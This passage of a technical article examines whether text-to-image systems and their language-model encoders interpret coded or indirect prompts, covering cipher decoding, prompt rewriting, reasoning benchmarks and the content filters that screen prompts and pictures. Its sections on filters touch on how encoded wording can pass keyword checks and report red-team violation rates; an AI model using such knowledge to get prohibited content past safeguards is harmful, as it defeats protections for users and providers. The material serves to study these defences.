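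The scoring is also stricter than image generation requires. One wrong letter in a 134-character passage counts as a failure, but an image model might still produce a cube from a decoded prompt containing "a red cubo".

Li and colleagues found signs that the models relied on likely wording. Some answers contained synonyms of the original words, which letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. When the researchers added noise to 40 highly predictable passages, Claude's accuracy dropped from 59% to 25%. o1 was less accurate on longer passages, with 48% accuracy on the shorter group (averaging 70 characters) and 34% on the longer group (averaging 182).

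Part of the difficulty was identifying the cipher. Naming it in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 32 percentage points, but Claude's by only 5. Base64 is easier to identify because it often has a recognizable appearance.

### Base64 and invented ciphers in 2026

Newer models decode common codes almost without error. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families had to recover messages from texts containing Base64 or hexadecimal (Base16). Each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 to 55 of 56 hexadecimal ones.

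Any doubt about whether language models can decode Base64, for example when they rewrite a user's prompt, is therefore out of date.

Success with common codes doesn't extend to every cipher. *Rashid* (2026) describes tests in which researchers used invented ciphers to encode text in languages such as Hindi, Turkish and Polish. They asked a model to decipher and then translate each text, and gave it examples and the meanings of words. For most of the languages, the model wrongly guessed that the hidden text was English.

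The model's translations of the enciphered text still scored 36 on a measure of overlap with the correct text, compared with 61 when it received the text without a cipher. It had pieced them together from the word meanings and examples without deciphering the text, so anyone who looked only at the translations might have thought it had broken the cipher.

### Decoding in one pass

When a language model serves as a text encoder, it processes the prompt in a single pass, and the image network receives only its hidden states, the vectors its layers produce. The model can't write out steps as a chatbot does, so high accuracy in written answers doesn't show that its vectors for a Base64 prompt contain the decoded message.

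Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters to finish the task. When they had it go through the same decoding steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers, which was zero at most shifts. The same happened when they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down.

This result is limited evidence about encoders. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that models can learn to compute without writing out the steps if their training requires it. The peak at ROT13 also suggests that some coded strings are directly associated with their words. An encoder could use such an association in one pass, as it does when it relates "lic" to a pelican. This is more likely to work for common words in ROT13 than in Base64, where a word's encoded spelling depends on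 its position in the text.

*GRAN-TED* compares written answers and vectors more directly, although with ordinary text. Li and colleagues asked three of their encoders questions about the captions, and each answered about 98% correctly. Given the same models' last-layer vectors, the small network picked the true statement only 45% to 55% of the time. UMT5-XXL and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same on the questions but nine percentage points apart on the vector test.

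The small network has only two layers and condenses each text into a single vector, so a full image network might extract more. Even so, a model can answer a question about a text without the answer being easy to find in its vectors. With normalised averaging, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason in writing before answering scored 56.5%, no better than the standard version's 56.8%.

A language model still has a better chance than CLIP of decoding Base64 in one pass. It usually has more layers, its tokenizer typically preserves capitals, and its training text contains more code and technical material. It also wouldn't need to recover every letter, because vectors that vaguely suggest a red cube might influence the picture.

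The choice of layer could decide whether an image model receives the meaning of a coded prompt. The text most likely to follow a piece of Base64 is more Base64, so the last layers of a language model may mainly represent the next characters of the code. If the model works out the meaning at all, that meaning is more likely to be in the middle layers. An image model that takes vectors from several layers, as FLUX.2 does, would then have an advantage over one that uses only the last. In models such as Mistral, as in CLIP, the meaning of a coded word could also appear only towards the end of its code.

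None of the four encoder comparisons included coded prompts, and the cipher studies scored written answers, not vectors or pictures. An image model with a language model as its encoder might be able to draw the subject of a Base64 prompt without rewriting it first, but none of these studies tested this.

The test by Li and colleagues could be adapted to check the vectors by encoding each caption in Base64, leaving the statements in plain English, and counting how often the true statement's vector was closest. A score near 25% would mean the small network found no usable trace of the message. A score close to the one for plain captions would be strong evidence of decoding in one pass, especially if it also held for captions with unlikely content.

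A test with pictures would need an open model with prompt rewriting turned off. The prompts could be harmless descriptions of varied subjects in plain English, ROT13 and Base64, along with random strings that look like Base64. Judges would try to match the descriptions to the pictures without knowing which description produced which picture. If the vectors passed the first test but the judges did no better than chance, the encoder would have decoded the message but the image network would have failed to use it.

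## Observation of deployed image generators

In ChatGPT and similar services, a language model may interpret the prompt before image generation begins, and users often can't turn this step off. The image then depends on several steps that an outsider can't easily separate, so it is weak evidence about the text encoder.

### Rewritten prompts in DALL-E 3

OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes it as a diffusion model with a U-Net and a T5-XXL text encoder. A captioning model wrote 95% of the training captions, describing each picture in detail, including the surroundings, the style and any visible text. An image model trained this way works best with long descriptions, which users seldom write, so GPT-4 expanded their prompts first. It was instructed to write 15 to 80 words.

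GPT-4 rewrote a badly misspelled prompt from DrawBench: "A smafml vessef epropoeilled on watvewr by ors, sauls, or han engie." Its version described a small vessel with oars, sails or an engine, and added a calm lake, a warm sun and birds, so T5 received correctly spelled English. Stable Diffusion 3, which also uses T5-XXL, often fails on DrawBench's misspelled prompts, according to Spingarn and colleagues. A good picture from DALL-E 3 would therefore be evidence that GPT-4 can interpret such spelling, but not that T5 can.

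Betker and colleagues also measured how rewriting prompts affected three image models. A version of GPT-4 that can process images judged whether each picture fitted the original prompt. The table shows the share of pictures it judged correct.

| Model | Original DrawBench prompts | Prompts rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| SDXL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

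DALL-E 3 gained the most, as expected from its training on long captions. SDXL may also have lost part of the longer prompts, since 80 words rarely fit into CLIP's 77 token positions. These figures cover all of DrawBench, so they don't show how much of the gain came from misspelled prompts.

Rewriting a prompt can't supply visual knowledge that the image model lacks. Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 drew the plant "Arum dioscoridis" wrongly. They attribute the error to the captioning model, which often invented species names, so the image model learned unreliable links between species names and pictures.

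Rewriting can also add things the user never asked for. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT made vague prompts more specific, for example by describing people in more varied ways. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none. An unexpected person in a picture could therefore come from the rewritten prompt rather than from the encoder's associations.

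Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for its DALL-E 3 service, states that customers could not turn off prompt rewriting. In its example, the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a description of more than 80 words that added a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. The same prompt could produce a different description each time.

This makes such a service unsuitable for experiments with nonsense words. Four pictures of a "snudgeoid" might look alike because the language model described the same creature each time, or differ because it wrote four different descriptions. Neither result would show how T5 handles the word. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, but the same problem affects newer products.

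### Current models from OpenAI and Google

Many newer products don't use diffusion, or their developers don't disclose whether they do. An autoregressive image model produces one token after another, much as a language model does, and a decoder turns the tokens into an image. The same network can process the prompt and generate the image tokens, so there may be no separate text encoder to study.

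| Model | How it makes pictures | Role of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | Diffusion | GPT-4 rewrites the prompt |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Diffusion | Encodes the prompt and can also rewrite it |
| GPT-4o image generation (2025) | Autoregressive | Generates the image itself |
| Nano Banana (2025) | Autoregressive | Generates the image itself, without a thinking step |
| Nano Banana Pro (2025) | Autoregressive | Works through the request before the final image |
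| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) | Undisclosed | Can reason and search the web before drawing |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator as part of GPT-4o's own architecture, which lets it use everything the model knows. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the later Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a mixture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that can reason and use tools to turn a basic prompt into a picture informed by research.

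OpenAI also still rewrites prompts. According to its guide for developers, which covers models up to Images 2.5, the language model handling a request automatically revises the prompt for its image tool. In the guide's example, a user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves open which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and makes both animals "cute and friendly". Someone who saw only the picture might think the image model had resolved the ambiguity itself.

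The service returns the revised prompt along with the picture, so testers can tell where the decoding happened. If the revised version of "YSByZWQgY3ViZQ==" mentions a red cube, the language model decoded the message. If it contains only the encoded string and the picture still shows a red cube, the decoding must have happened later.

Developers can also bypass the language model by using an interface that sends the request straight to the image model, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*. Even then, the image model may interpret the prompt in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes a setting in Images 2.6, released on 4 November 2026, that controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. The lowest value means little planning, but not necessarily none.

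Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* states that Nano Banana Pro, built on the language model Gemini 3 Pro, uses a "thinking" process by default to work through complex prompts. It also generates interim pictures to refine the composition before the final one. The original Nano Banana, built on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, does not support thinking, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana)*.

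A model with a thinking step can decode a coded prompt and write out the message before drawing. The original Nano Banana has no such step, so it is a better test of what a language model can do without writing out its reasoning, provided that no other part of Google's service rewrites the prompt.

### Informal tests with colours, code and web pages

In November and December 2025, a software developer published informal tests of both Google models, using prompts unlike ordinary captions. The developer chose the prompts, and most results rest on one or a few pictures, so the tests show what the models can do but not how often they succeed.

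One prompt asked for three kittens and specified the fur colours of one of them as #9F2B68 and #00FF00. It also asked for each kitten to have one eye in each of its two fur colours. Each hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as two-digit numbers in base 16, with a maximum of 255 in decimal. #9F2B68 is a dark purplish red, with 159 red, 43 green and 104 blue, and #00FF00 is pure green at full intensity.

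The original Nano Banana followed every instruction. ChatGPT gave only one of the three kittens eyes of two colours, and both colours were wrong.

The model could have memorised these two hex codes instead of decoding them, much as GPT-4 seems to have memorised words in ROT13. #00FF00 is common on web pages, and #9F2B68 may also appear in lists of named colours. A stronger test would use hundreds of random codes and measure how far each colour in the picture is from the requested one. CLIP would have particular difficulty with hex codes because its tokenizer splits "#9F2B68" into seven separate characters.

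Another prompt described refrigerator magnets that spell out a short program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The prompt did not contain the program, so each system had to write it. Nano Banana attempted the right code but got the indentation and text colours wrong. Nano Banana Pro indented the code correctly and added a line to test it. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 left out a necessary part of the program and added stray dashes.

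The developer also gave Nano Banana the 916-token source code of a simple web page and asked for a picture of the page. The overall layout and colours were right, but the lettering was flawed, some names from the code appeared as text on the page, and the sidebar had the wrong width. Nano Banana Pro did much better.

Source code is easier to interpret than a cipher because it contains readable words, such as button labels. A model could get much of the page right from these words. But the code specified the sidebar's width as a proportion of the page, so the model had to apply a rule to draw it correctly. The original Nano Banana got the width wrong, among other things.

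The developer also tested Nano Banana Pro on a prompt that required calculation, asking for a grid of the 64 Pokémon whose official numbers are the first 64 primes, with the drawing style depending on the number of digits. The model chose the right primes and characters but applied the styles only in part. In another test, its written reasoning correctly identified the characters of a recent animated film, but the picture didn't show them. The language model can therefore interpret a request correctly even when the image generator fails to carry it out.

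A reasoning step may remove what is unusual about a request. When the developer gave Nano Banana Pro pictures of an odd early design of the cartoon character Sonic, it drew the standard Sonic. The developer suspected that the thinking step had "corrected" the design. If so, it might also replace a nonsense word with a familiar one, or correct a spelling mistake that the user wanted to keep.

### Prompts that leave the subject unnamed

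Benchmarks of indirect prompts provide more systematic evidence on the effect of interpretation. In Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, the prompts describe a subject without naming it. "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", for example, requires a violin. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts on culture, time and space, and natural science. GPT-4o rates each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality, which together give the score

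$$\text{WiScore}=\frac{0.7\times\text{Consistency}+0.2\times\text{Realism}+0.1\times\text{Aesthetic quality}}{2}$$

A beautiful, realistic picture of the wrong subject would still get 0.3, so a score of 0.32 doesn't mean that a model got about a third of the subjects right.

Niu and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to name the subject directly. For example, "The plant often gifted on Mother's Day" became "Carnation". The image models were the same in both tests, so the difference in results shows how much they improve when a language model identifies the subject first.

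| Model | Source of the text information | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| SDXL | Two CLIP-type encoders | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Two CLIP-type encoders and T5 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | The autoregressive model itself | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| BAGEL | A language model joined to a diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.73 |
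| Qwen-Image | A language model | 0.62 | 0.88 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored as high with prompts rewritten by a language model as FLUX.1-dev did with the original prompts. The language model had solved the difficult part of the task for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the equal scores are not evidence that the two systems have equally good text encoders.

All 20 models in the benchmark improved overall, by 0.16 to 0.36. Niu and colleagues observe that weaker models tended to gain the most, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an exception, gaining only 0.18. Naming the subject helps less if the image model can't draw it well.

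Qwen-Image gained 0.26 even though its text encoder is already a language model. That model could probably have answered many of the questions in writing, but its vectors for the indirect prompts led to the right pictures less reliably than its vectors for the direct ones. This is consistent with the gap between written answers and vectors that Li and colleagues found with ordinary captions.

BAGEL allows a closer comparison because it can write out its reasoning before drawing. Doing so raised its score on the original prompts from 0.52 to 0.70, close to the 0.73 it reached on prompts rewritten by GPT-4o. The model already contained much of the necessary information but used it better after writing it out. Its own reasoning helped more than GPT-4o's rewriting on cultural prompts (0.76 compared with 0.68) but much less on chemistry (0.58 compared with 0.81), perhaps because BAGEL lacked some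 of the necessary information.

A Base64 prompt is also indirect, since the system has to work out the subject before drawing it. WISE contains no coded prompts, so its scores don't measure how well any model decodes them. The scores do suggest that writing the message in plain text would help even a model that can decode it.

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-ReasonBench*, use 800 prompts, with 200 in each of four groups:

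- **Idioms.** In "He told a funny joke to break the ice", the picture should show people relaxing at a meeting.
- **Designs.** A request for a poster may give only its purpose and leave the text and layout to the model.
- **Unnamed subjects.** The first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, is Dolly the sheep.
- **Science.** An iron ball on a trampoline should stretch the surface downwards.

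The idioms are especially useful for testing whether a model interprets a prompt or responds to familiar fragments of it. A model that responds mainly to the word "ice" would draw ice, whereas one that understands the idiom would not need to. The ROT13 word "pyrex" ("clerk") is useful in much the same way, because the two explanations predict different pictures.

For each prompt, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions about what a correct picture should contain, and a second model answered them from the picture. For prompts about unnamed subjects or science, questions that required inference counted for 70% of the accuracy score, and questions about details stated in the prompt counted for 30%. On 400 pictures, these scores agreed with human ratings better than CLIP scores did.

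Sun and colleagues tested 14 models. Commercial systems such as GPT-Image-1, the model behind GPT-4o's image generation, clearly outperformed the open ones. The researchers interpret this gap as a difference in reasoning and knowledge, which is plausible for the complete systems. But it is weak evidence about text encoders, because the researchers ran every model with its default settings, and a commercial service may by default use a language model to revise the prompt. *R2I-Bench* (2025), a larger collection of 3,068 prompts, also covers types of reasoning that a literal prompt doesn't require. Such benchmarks would need to test each system with and without prompt rewriting, as WISE does, to show which component did the reasoning.

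### Content checks before the picture exists

The distinction between strings and meaning also matters when providers decide which requests to refuse. Providers and researchers have shown that string matching alone is not enough. A keyword filter also ignores context, so it may block a harmless sentence that uses a listed word in another sense. Other checks examine the prompt's embedding, the meaning of the request or the finished picture.

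Some filters check the text embedding, which is the set of vectors that the image network will receive. Latent Guard applies a trained classifier to these vectors, while GuardT2I translates them back into words. Both can detect a subject even when the prompt contains no words from a blocklist, because captions of similar pictures tend to have similar vectors.

An embedding check can also predict the image model's mistakes. In the LEAF experiments, the misspelling "griezly" led Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw a footballer. An embedding check might have detected football in that prompt and so predicted the picture correctly, even though the user wanted a bear.

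False alarms are likely where the embedding loses information. CLIP's summary vector preserves negation poorly, so the vector for "a street without cars" may closely resemble one for a request for cars. Many classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which the system blocks a prompt. A lower threshold catches more prohibited prompts but also blocks more harmless ones with similar embeddings.

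Translating the embedding into words makes it easier for a reviewer to see what the system found. But the translation can be wrong, as T5's own decoder sometimes was in tests by Kaplan and colleagues. A system trained for this purpose might do better, but any errors could hide a prohibited subject or add one that wasn't in the prompt.

A language model can check the prompt itself, where negation and word order are still intact. It can also check text that isn't in plain English, since current language models decode common codes almost without error. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes such a check before the request reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about intent and OpenAI's rules, then examines all the text and pictures the user supplied. Because it examines them together, it can detect a problem that isn't apparent from the instruction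 or the picture alone.

The order of prompt rewriting and content filtering affects what the filter can detect. In the DALL-E 3 service that Microsoft documented, rewriting came first, so the filter could examine a clear description in ordinary English even if the user's wording had been hard to interpret.

OpenAI tested its complete set of checks with prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. The table shows the results in percent.

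| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. Even with prompts designed to cause violations, more than three quarters of the requests produced a safe picture, so a stricter check on the prompt could have refused many requests unnecessarily.

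The test included no ordinary, harmless prompts, so it can't show how often the checks produce false alarms. Even a low rate would matter, because people create four billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products, according to Mediasat. If the checks wrongly blocked 1% of that number, users would lose 40 million harmless pictures a week.

### Checks on the finished picture

A check on the finished picture can detect prohibited content whether it came from the user's words, a rewritten prompt or an unexpected association in the text encoder. But the check can run only after the system has used the time and computing power to generate the picture.

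OpenAI built such a classifier for DALL-E 3 to detect racy pictures. It uses CLIP's unmodified image encoder to turn a picture into a vector and a small additional network to score that vector. At first, the developers labelled a training picture unsafe if a text classifier had flagged its prompt as unsafe. Many of those pictures were harmless, and the wrong labels made the image classifier less accurate.

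Better labels and other changes to the training reduced false alarms considerably. In one test, the first version detected 88.9% of racy pictures and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the others. The final version detected 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4%. Even this lower rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones if few pictures break the rules. The share of flagged pictures that are harmless is

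$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+d\,p}$$

where $f$ is the rate of false alarms, $d$ the detection rate and $p$ the share of all pictures that break the rules. With the final version's rates, 92% of flagged pictures would be harmless if one picture in 100 broke the rules, and 52% if one in ten did. A provider can reduce false alarms with a stricter threshold, but the classifier would then miss more prohibited pictures.

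Small details are also hard to detect. An intermediate version of the classifier detected 48% of 64 hard examples, many of which had only a small prohibited area. The developers then created training pictures by pasting part of a racy picture into a harmless one. They also pasted harmless parts into harmless pictures, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. This raised detection to 64%. Checking three overlapping sections of each picture, instead of only the centre, raised it to 78%. Neither change increased the rate of false alarms in the main test.

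When the classifier flagged a picture as racy, DALL-E 3 could also run the prompt again instead of withholding the picture, using the classifier to steer the denoising steps away from racy content. This is a form of classifier guidance, the method that preceded classifier-free guidance. On a set of difficult prompts that didn't ask for racy content, the rate of racy pictures fell to 0.7%. A false alarm may then mean only a longer wait and a slightly different picture for the user.
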